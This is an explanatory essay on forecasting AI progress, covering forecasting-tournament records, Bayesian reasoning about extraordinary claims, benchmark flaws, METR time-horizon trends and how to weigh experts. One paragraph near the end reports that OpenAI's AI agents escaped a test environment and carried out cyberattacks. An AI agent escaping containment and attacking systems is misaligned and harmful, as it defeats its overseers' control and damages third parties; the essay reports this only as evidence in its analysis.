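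The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, gave probabilities for 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores for the 38 questions whose answers are now known.

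The forecasters' biggest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI progress, though by less, on MATH, the exam questions of MMLU, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. Across all four tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

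A single surprise at 2.3% proves little, but four in a row look much worse. The same advance in language models pushed up all four outcomes, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for all four together, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The superforecasters were too cautious about AI and too hopeful about climate technology, so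 a general rule such as "expect more than you think" wouldn't have corrected both errors. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Two crude rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Many questions suited these rules because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. But a rule that always predicts no change can have an excellent average score and still miss the rare event that matters, and this one would have missed the olympiad gold. The median of the forecasters' answers was a good deal more accurate than the individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule,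 but it didn't beat the trend rule.

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whom to trust about the distant future, on which the groups disagree widely. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median expert put it at 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument, with money for persuading people, barely changed either group's views. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so the scores don't show which group to trust.

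The experts weren't a random sample of their fields, either. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* point out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of that movement worry about such risks more than most people do. About half of the experts dropped out before the end.

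Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how well the best AI system would do by the end of 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median forecast was 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

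One reader of that article noticed that the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier systems had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. The jump in what AI systems could do was therefore smaller than a rise from 7% to 33% suggests. The experts were still wrong, but on a test this small, two or three problems can make a forecast look wrong by five years.

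### A year of AI, forecast in advance

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked the public to forecast the coming year in AI, and 421 people answered. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. A group with these views seems especially likely to expect too much of AI. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened.

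| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
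| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were roughly right. They were very close on two tests, somewhat low on OSWorld and much too low on Cybench, where many people thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish alarming scores. The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may be partly due to errors in the benchmark. Epoch AI doubted this, assuming that 5–10% of the problems had errors. But in February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which found that at least 59% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a score of 88% may have been out of reach for a system that solved every problem honestly.

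Revenue is the exception. People who thought AI might soon replace all human labour expected the leading companies to earn about half of what they did. The organisers had given them an old figure for OpenAI, and the true starting point was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the correct figure would have given too low a forecast, at $19.2 billion. The same people overestimated public concern by a factor of three, because some of them expected job losses and safety fears to alarm voters within the year.

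Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving 60% for hacking, 65% for the ability to act independently and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. On the survey as a whole, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

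The best-known detailed forecast of that period was *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes AI systems taking over AI research and progress speeding up dramatically within about two years. Early in 2026, the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025. They found that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule, but estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. For instance, they had expected AI agents to reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was still 80.9% in December.

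At 65% of the expected pace, a development forecast for a year ahead takes about eighteen months. That error is modest compared with Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion, which took forty years to come true. However, the forecasters graded themselves, and the scenario's most dramatic claims concern later years. In the same year, AI progressed more slowly than *AI 2027* had predicted but faster than the tournament's superforecasters had expected.

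### Which errors keep coming back

Dates are the weakest part of most technology forecasts. Fye and colleagues found that experts were better at predicting what would happen than when, and only one long-range forecast in seven came close to its date. Somebody who believes a technology is coming should therefore spread the probability of its arrival over many more years than feels natural. This makes arrival by an early deadline less likely, but still leaves a real chance that the technology will arrive much sooner than the central estimate, as the olympiad gold did.

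Both enthusiasts and sceptics have been overconfident. Kahn and Wiener gave a probability of more than 83% to a list of forecasts, fewer than half of which came true, and Rutherford gave almost no chance to a technology that worked within ten years. Less extreme probabilities would have improved both kinds of forecast. How much less extreme they should be depends on the question, because a forecaster who never goes below 10% will do badly on the many unlikely events that don't happen.

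Benchmarks and social effects need separate forecasts. In 2025 the same forecasters were nearly right about test scores, far too low about revenue and far too high about public concern, so no single correction would have fixed all three. If Dev concludes from these records that he has been too cautious about what AI will be able to do, he might raise his 60% for capability to 80%. He would have no reason to raise his figures for adoption or job losses, so his estimate for Amodei's prediction would go from 15% to 20%.

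## How much evidence a bold claim needs

Dev can use past forecasts to judge how far to trust forecasters in general, but he also has to decide how much a particular piece of evidence should change his mind. Sceptics often answer that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The astronomer Carl Sagan made the phrase famous in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*, in a discussion of levitation, alien visitors and razor blades that supposedly stay sharp inside pyramids. He never defined "extraordinary", as Deming (2016) complains in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, and people have since used the phrase against almost anything they find hard to believe.

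### From miracles to odds

The idea is much older than Sagan. Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". If someone told him that a dead man had been restored to life, he would ask whether it was more likely that this had happened or that the witness was lying or deceived. He would accept testimony of a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

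Laplace used probability to work out how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs. His example of an extraordinary event was drawing the only black ball from an urn of a million balls. Suppose a witness who is right 999 times in 1,000 reports that the black ball was drawn. Before the report, the odds that the ball was black were 1 to 999,999. The report is 999 times as probable if the ball was black as if it was white, so the odds rise to about 1 to 1,000, and the witness is still almost certainly wrong despite being so reliable.

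Now suppose the balls are numbered from one to a million, and the same witness reports that ball 417,233 was drawn. This was just as improbable as drawing the black ball, but she is almost certainly right. If another ball had been drawn, she would have had to make a mistake and also pick this number out of 999,999 wrong ones. If she is equally likely to pick any wrong number, the likelihood ratio is nearly a billion, and the chance that she is right is 99.9%.

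The evidence a claim needs depends both on how improbable the event is and on how easily the same report could have come about if the event hadn't happened. Every mistake about the urn with one black ball produces the same exciting report. Announcements about AI have a similar problem, because people who wrongly think a breakthrough is near are more likely to call a press conference than people who wrongly think it is far off. Hume noticed that people enjoy surprise and wonder, and that this makes them readier to believe marvels and pass them on.

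Bayes' rule makes Sagan's phrase exact. The lower the prior odds, the higher the likelihood ratio must be to reach a given credence. A claim with a prior of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. Evidence that is 20 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false has a likelihood ratio of 20, and raises those odds to 20 to 99, or about 17%. The same evidence would raise a claim from 30% to about 90%. Raising the 1% claim to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 99, and raising it to 90% takes 891.

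Extraordinary evidence can consist of several ordinary pieces gathered over time. Five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.5, have a combined ratio of about 98. But five benchmark scores that rose because the same model improved are far from independent, so their ratios can't simply be multiplied.

### Strange claims and improbable ones

Deming reserves the word "extraordinary" for claims that a mass of observations directly contradicts. A report that a piece of lead hung in the air is extraordinary in this sense, because people have watched lead fall countless times. The claim that someone could build a flying machine was new but not extraordinary, because the falling stones people had seen had no wings or engines and so weren't evidence against it. McMahon, in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, a chapter with the same title as Deming's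 paper, similarly accepts Sagan's rule for claims known to be highly improbable but not for every claim.

This distinction is useful, but Deming takes it too far. He says past failures count against a new experiment only if the apparatus and circumstances were identical in all respects. No two experiments are, so by that standard hardly any claim would be extraordinary. He thinks cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear energy at room temperature, was not an extraordinary claim when it was new. But physicists already had good evidence about how strongly nuclei repel each other, and that evidence applied even to an apparatus nobody had tried. He also treats extraordinary evidence as a very large number of observations, so that it would take a million and one reports of lead floating to outweigh a million observations of it falling. A likelihood ratio is a better measure, because one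 careful observation can outweigh a thousand casual ones.

Hume gave a more helpful example, an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports he heard of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", because frost was unlike anything in his experience, though not contrary to it. It made sense for him to want strong testimony, even though the reports were true. If he had given frost a 1% chance, reports from three independent travellers, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would have raised it to 91%. No number of reports would have been enough if he had given it no chance at all.

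Nobody has observed anything that rules out the claim that AGI is near. Davidson calculated that seventy years of failure to build it count modestly against the claim.

People also call a claim extraordinary when they mean that its consequences would be enormous. Deming's example is a 2007 hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America about 12,900 years ago and set off a sudden cooling. Two critics called it an extraordinary claim, though geologists had found iridium and traces of widespread fire in layers of that age. The hypothesis is still disputed, but the dispute should be about the iridium and the fires. Large consequences don't make an event less likely. They may make people more willing to spread false reports of it, which is a reason to give each report a lower likelihood ratio.

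### The exceptional century

Another argument for a heavy burden of proof is that few centuries can be among the most important there will ever be. Anyone who says that AI will soon decide humanity's future is saying that we happen to live in one. The philosopher William MacAskill argued along these lines in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, where a "hinge" is a time when people have unusual influence over the long-run future. Karnofsky sets out a simple version in *Forecasting transformative AI* and says it is close to his own biggest reason for hesitating.

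Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, and the chance that a given one is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky puts the probability that this is the most important century at 15–30%. Raising the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 15% requires evidence that is about 17,600 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

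Karnofsky replies that the present already looks unusual, even without considering AI. If billions of years lie ahead, people alive now are among the earliest humans. For most of the past, populations were tiny and technology barely advanced. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and he thinks it can't keep growing at the current rate for more than another 80 centuries or so. He suggests a 10% chance that humanity will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, or about 1 in 1,000 per century. He admits that, without further evidence, his own estimate is still about a hundred times too high. His range of 15–30% is 150 to 300 times the 1-in-1,000 figure.

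The premise that we should treat our century as a random draw from all centuries looks weak, because we know roughly where ours falls. Suppose there will be 10 million centuries. A random one has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among the first 10,000, yet nobody doubts that ours would be. This coincidence may be evidence against so long a future, but a shorter future has fewer centuries, so the burden of proof would be smaller too.

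Karnofsky's reply also depends on a choice of reference class. If the most important century has to fall within the current burst of growth, which has lasted two centuries and can last at most 80 more centuries, the prior is about 1 in 82. A likelihood ratio of around 14 is then enough to reach 15%. A sceptic can fairly ask why it has to fall within that period. But the change of reference class has cut the required likelihood ratio from 17,600 to 14 without anyone learning anything about AI, so neither figure deserves much weight.

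The argument also applies to fewer claims than people suppose. Only one century can be the most important, but several can contain a transformative technology. AI could put half of junior lawyers out of work without making this the most important century, so Amodei's prediction needs no extra evidence because of this argument. A forecast of AGI by 2036 needs only a little more. The argument mainly raises the evidence needed for the further claim that AI will settle the future for good.

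Economic history gives sceptics firmer evidence. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while the AI that Karnofsky has in mind could imply growth of 100% a year or more. He accepts that this makes him particularly sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier, though he still put the chance by then above 10%. He replies that growth accelerated over the longer run of history, and that one projection of this trend gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. But two centuries of steady growth are contrary observations of the kind that Deming asks for, and they are more recent than the acceleration Karnofsky cites. They are much stronger evidence against an economy that doubles every year than against AGI.

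### Runaway growth

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate and quickly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that this requires a kind of growth that is rare and hard to sustain, so defenders of the idea should provide strong evidence for it.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that researchers find the easy ideas first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A process also tends to run at the speed of its slowest step, and chips, electricity and experiments all have physical limits. Finally, large increases in computing power have often produced only modest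 gains in performance.

Whether these reasons are enough depends on how fast research effort grows compared with the difficulty of research. Suppose that doubling the ability of AI systems also doubles the amount of research they do. The next doubling will take one and a half times as long if it needs three times as much research, but only three-quarters as long if it needs one and a half times as much. Bloom's figures show that research gets harder, but in his data the extra effort came from hiring people, not from the chips themselves. Thorstad is right that a believer in runaway growth has to argue that effort will grow faster than difficulty. Nobody has yet measured either well enough to settle the question.

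People on both sides of disputes over bold claims often shift the burden of proof to the other side, which Pigliucci and Boudry call little more than a rhetorical move. They think the concept is useful when people state it in terms of Bayesian decision theory. For AI, this means giving each claim its own prior. Someone who starts at 3% for AGI by 2036 and well below 1% for runaway growth by then, for example, would need different evidence for each claim.

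### Demonstrations and test scores

A forecaster who starts from a 3% base rate for AGI by the end of 2036 needs evidence with a total likelihood ratio of about 32 to reach an even chance. Most AI news has a likelihood ratio far below that.

Demonstrations are the weakest evidence. A company that shows one impressive result may have tried a hundred times, and it would show its best one whether AGI was five years away or fifty. SHRDLU's demonstration in 1971 was impressive, but AGI was still decades away. One demonstration is enough, however, to refute a claim that no machine can do a particular thing, so sceptics who make such claims should expect some of them to be proved wrong.

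Benchmark scores are better evidence, because somebody else sets the questions and failures count, but they still depend on details that headlines leave out. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's test, is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, but when the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% in another that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI.

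Both scores are real. The 62.7% is the one to compare with other models' scores, because all the models were tested under the same conditions. The 99.9% is closer to what a customer could get, because customers can let the model use tools. But not all of the rise from 0.5% in March to 99.9% in September is progress in the model.

Even the lower figure is a very large jump in six months. But AI systems had already reached 98% on the original ARC-AGI without being able to do all of people's cognitive work, so high scores on such puzzles can come well before AGI. Suppose a jump of this size had a 50% chance of happening if AGI will arrive by 2036 and a 20% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio would be 2.5, which would raise a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2036 from 3% to about 7%. These chances are guesses, but a forecaster who moves from 3% to 50% on this result alone has to explain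 why the jump would have been 32 times less likely if AGI won't arrive by then.

Benchmarks can also be wrong. For years people quoted differences of two or three points on SWE-bench Verified, which had two faults. Faulty tests may have kept honest scores below 88%, while OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which pushed scores up. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" that September.

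The best scores come from problems that nobody could have trained on, with forecasts recorded beforehand. If sceptics and enthusiasts gave a result different probabilities, that result is evidence for the side that thought it more likely.

### More code, not much more software

Evidence from real work comes closer to what most people mean when they say AI will change the world. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports a study of software developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

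Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, checking it and fixing what breaks. If AI makes only the coding faster, by a factor of 2.8, the whole job takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of the original time, so the team can release 1.3 times as often. Even if the coding took no time at all, releases would rise by only about 56%, which illustrates Thorstad's point about the slowest step.

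The 36% is only the share that would fit the figures, and there are other explanations. Some of the new code may be poor, or it may belong to projects that haven't come out yet. Companies can take years to reorganise around a new tool, so the effect could be weak at first even if a large one is coming. If AI systems start to take over the checking and deciding too, releases could catch up quickly.

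This study gives Dev better evidence about adoption and effect than any test score could, and a reason not to treat "2.8 times as much code" as "2.8 times as much output". It is weaker evidence about AGI, because a gap of this size could appear shortly before AGI or decades before. Strong results in real work would distinguish "soon" from "not soon" better than any other available evidence, though they would come late. If AGI were far off, it would be hard to explain why companies were handing whole projects to AI systems and customers were happy with the results.

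### A trend at the edge of its ruler

People who think AGI is near often point to a chart from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR times software engineers on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's "time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4, from 2023, has a time horizon of about 4 minutes. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with a doubling time of more than six months since 2019.

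A trend is stronger evidence than a single score, since a lucky result or one clever trick can't produce seven years of steady growth. But METR has too few long tasks to extend its chart reliably. In May 2026 it put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at no less than 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

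The human times are also less certain than they look. METR typically had about four engineers attempt a task and counted only the successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks where this gave no valid time, it used an expert's figure. Nguyen and Fithian still find that human time predicts difficulty well across the whole set, and they don't dispute the exponential growth. But they warn that tasks beyond 30 hours will be hard to build, and that nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising with length in the same way. They also cite other researchers who found only a weak link between human time and AI success in video understanding and in a broad range of economically useful tasks.

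Anyone who extends the trend to month-long projects assumes that the growth will continue and that software tasks with automatic scoring are representative of the rest of people's work. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for an employer.

### Why early data cannot settle the shape

Sceptics like to say that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve. That is true, and it is surprisingly little help. The standard S-curve is the logistic, which climbs to a ceiling L:

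y = L/(1 + e^(−rt)),

where r is the early growth rate and t is the time from the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, this is almost the same as the exponential Le^(rt). Dividing one by the other gives

logistic ÷ exponential = 1/(1 + e^(rt)) = 1 − y/L.

The percentage by which a logistic curve falls below the matching exponential equals the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 4% of its ceiling, the logistic is only 4% below the exponential. No measurement of AI is precise enough to detect a gap that small. In March 2026, for example, a correction to METR's method lowered some recent time-horizon estimates by up to 20%.

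The gap then widens quickly. If the early doubling time is four months, the logistic takes about 18 months to go from 4% of its ceiling to 50%, and by then the exponential forecast is twice the true value. Anyone who waits for the bend to appear in the data will see it late. But even someone who is sure a bend is coming needs to know where the ceiling is. If 16 hours were 4% of the ceiling, the ceiling would be 400 hours, or ten working weeks. AI systems that could do ten-week projects might change the world a good deal before the curve flattened.

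In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models to find when growth began to slow. They got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, so theirs implied that horizons would stop at a few hours. This was wrong almost immediately, because Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

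The S-curve's fit looked excellent, with a squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizons themselves, so the few newest models, which had the longest horizons, dominated the result. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so a miss by a factor of two counted equally for old and new models. The S-curve also had an extra parameter to adjust. Ge and colleagues admitted that the comparison wasn't fair and that data alone can't rule out either curve.

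Their other model is more interesting and has held up longer. It treats AI ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step. Each follows its own S-curve, with midpoints in November 2024 and June 2026. Because the second rises as the first flattens, their product can look exponential for years. It stops looking exponential when no new technology takes over. This model and METR's trend give similar forecasts until about July 2026, then diverge.

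*empiricists vs extrapolators*, from the American advocacy group FAI, says that AI models released on the day of the paper had "effectively" debunked it. Those models refuted the simple S-curve but couldn't refute the two-part model, which also predicted rapid progress in early 2026. Unfortunately, the two forecasts diverge just where METR's tasks run out. Other measures show no plateau so far. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, about as fast as before.

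### Extrapolating anyway

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander uses the Wharton paper as his best example of predicting too early that a trend will level off. He also cites the United Nations, which kept predicting that falling birth rates would level out, though in many countries they kept falling. Energy forecasters expected yearly additions of solar power to stop growing, and were wrong year after year. He argues that growth has to stop some time, but that there is no reason to expect it to stop just when an analyst starts to feel it has gone far enough.

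It is best to understand what drives a trend, as an engineer might have worked out the top speed of a jet. Alexander's example of a real S-curve is the airspeed record, which successive generations of engine raised until it levelled off at about 3,500 km/h. For people who don't know what drives a trend, he recommends Lindy's law, the "another Y years" rule of thumb that Davidson criticised. He dates the AI trend from 2019, so it has run for seven years, and by this rule the chance that it ends within the next two is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

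The answer depends on the starting date, which Alexander sets at the last time the trend changed. In METR's data, the pace roughly doubled around 2024. If that was the last change, the current pace has lasted only about two years, and the chance that it ends within another two is 1 − 2/4, or 50%. His examples are also a selection. A critic could list people who extended a curve for too long, including Kurzweil in his forecast of life expectancy.

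The main objection to all this is that a trend proves little unless we know what causes it. A healthy baby may double its birth weight in five months. At that rate it would weigh 14 tonnes on its fifth birthday, but parents don't expect this because they know that children's growth slows. Extending METR's trend also gives strange results. With a doubling time of four months, a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 becomes a working year by summer 2028 and an entire 40-year career by spring 2030. Nobody could time a person on a task that long, so it isn't clear what such a horizon would mean.

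The objection is right about long extrapolations but too strong for short ones. Simple trend rules did as well as skilled people in forecasting tournaments, without using any information about causes. The causes of a trend usually don't disappear suddenly, so it is reasonable to extend METR's line by a doubling or two. Each further doubling depends more on things the line can't show, such as whether companies can keep increasing their spending on computers, or whether researchers will find another technique as productive as training models to reason. Alexander and the Wharton researchers agree more than their tone suggests, since both think progress comes in waves. They disagree about whether the next wave will arrive in time.

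### Amara's law and the hype cycle

People often use two generalisations to try to judge what stage a new technology has reached. Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future in California, said that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The consultancy Gartner has published its "hype cycle" since 1995, in which a new technology climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rises slowly to a plateau where it is useful.

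Amara's law fits some well-known cases, including the internet around 2000. But Amara didn't say how long the short run is, so the law is very hard to refute. It also leaves out technologies that never amounted to anything, whose long-run effects people overestimated too. And it fails for the 2025 revenue of AI companies, which even the enthusiasts in AI Digest's survey underestimated.

The hype cycle makes a more definite claim, and the evidence counts against it. *The Economist* tracked technologies over time for *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024) and found that perhaps a fifth went through the whole sequence. Six in ten of those that fell into the trough never came out. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016 and found that more than fifty of some two hundred technologies appeared for only a single year.

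Both generalisations let people keep whatever view they started with, because an enthusiast can explain a disappointing year as the trough before the recovery and a sceptic can explain an impressive one as the peak before the fall. If Dev used the cycle at all, he should use the *Economist*'s count as a base rate, which gives a technology that has disappointed people about a 40% chance of coming back. To apply that to AI, he would first have to say what would count as a disappointment.

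## Judging those who make the claim and those who deny it

Few people can check METR's task timings or fit their own S-curve to them. Dev has to rely on what other people tell him about AI, and many of them stand to gain money, status or funding if he believes them. He has to estimate how likely they would be to say the same thing if it were false, which he can do without deciding whether they are honest.

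### What an announcement is worth

Suppose a company has a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the announcement would raise a 3% estimate to about 3.4%. The company's silence would be more informative, because its likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.2 would halve the odds.

Suppose a critic who has built a career on calling AI overrated concedes that AGI is near. If the critic would concede this with probability 0.5 when AGI is near and 0.05 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 10, which raises a prior probability of 3% to 24%. Testimony against a speaker's own interest is strong evidence because the speaker would rarely give it without good reason.

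*Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, some of it funded by non-profit organisations and the rest by drug companies. Of the non-profit studies, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of the company-funded ones. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies can choose to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. Whatever the reason, a reader learns a good deal from a company-funded study that finds a problem, but little from one that finds none.

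Dev should apply the same test to everyone:

- AI companies attract investors and staff by seeming close to AGI. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), their shifting dates often reflect funding cycles and competition. That may explain why Sam Altman asserted in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. It's a worse explanation of Shane Legg's forecast. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028 back in 2011, long before the present boom.
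- Investors who own AI shares gain from optimism, and those who have bet against the shares gain from gloom.
- Safety advocates depend on donors who think the danger is real, so most of them would issue warnings in either case.
- Professional critics sell books and talks to people who want to hear that AI is overrated. When Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, disputes that a new model is AGI, he may well be right, but Dev has to learn this from his reasons, because Marcus would probably have objected anyway.

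A source can also have competing interests. Peter McCrory's finding that AI had not materially raised US unemployment seems to go against his company's interest, because its chief executive had predicted the opposite. But a company accused of destroying jobs also has a motive to publish reassuring figures.

### Spending, resignations and pauses

People can easily say things they don't believe, so it seems sensible to watch what they do. A costly signal is an action so expensive that someone who didn't believe the claim would be unlikely to take it. In 2026, AI companies and their staff have done several expensive things.

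Those who make the claim have spent a great deal of money. Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, puts investment in AI infrastructure at $650–700 billion for the year. This spending shows only that they think the possible gain is worth the price. If a company pays $100 billion for a chance at a prize worth $2 trillion, the purchase makes sense whenever the chance of winning is above 5%. Ordinary sales of AI software might also cover the cost without AGI. Some of the money comes from lenders, who need the borrower to stay solvent but don't need AGI to arrive. By early September, the largest technology companies had issued nearly $280 billion of debt that year for AI, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*.

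Resignations are harder to explain by self-interest. In September 2026, NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had quit before his equity vested, warning that AI could kill all humans. Giving up equity is good evidence that he meant it, but much weaker evidence that he is right, because AI companies employ so many people. Suppose that each of 1,000 researchers has a 1% chance of quitting in alarm in a given year if the danger is great and a 0.5% chance if it is small. The chance that at least one of them quits is over 99% in both cases, so knowing that someone quit is almost no help in judging the danger. Exactly ten resignations would be about seven times as likely if the danger is great. The number of resignations, compared with the number of people who could have resigned, is therefore better evidence than any single case.

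OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September, as Axios and the Associated Press reported. A company that pauses loses time while its rivals keep working. But OpenAI had also admitted that its AI agents had escaped a test environment in July and carried out cyberattacks, so it had reason to reassure regulators and customers even if it thought AGI was decades away. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI was having trouble controlling its models. They are weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, and almost no evidence about whether law firms will stop hiring juniors.

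Calling for a slowdown requires less sacrifice than pausing. GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening* reports that Amodei asked for one in September and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. All three may be sincere, but a slowdown that binds everyone would also help the leading company stay ahead.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

Goldman's main question is what a layperson should do when two experts disagree about something the layperson can't assess. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

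A layperson usually can't check an expert's technical premises, but can often tell who is doing better in a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly can't, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that a quick and confident manner is a poor guide, since anyone can practise it. Dev may not be able to judge the statistics of people who extend METR's trend, but he can notice whether they have any reply to the objection that long tasks are scarce.

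Counting experts is less helpful than it seems. Suppose that X believes a claim and Y agrees. By Bayes' rule, the two opinions together have a likelihood ratio equal to X's own ratio multiplied by

P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false).

If Y follows X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence, and neither does that of a thousand followers like Y. Their agreement counts only if they had some chance of noticing if X was wrong, for example because they ran their own experiment.

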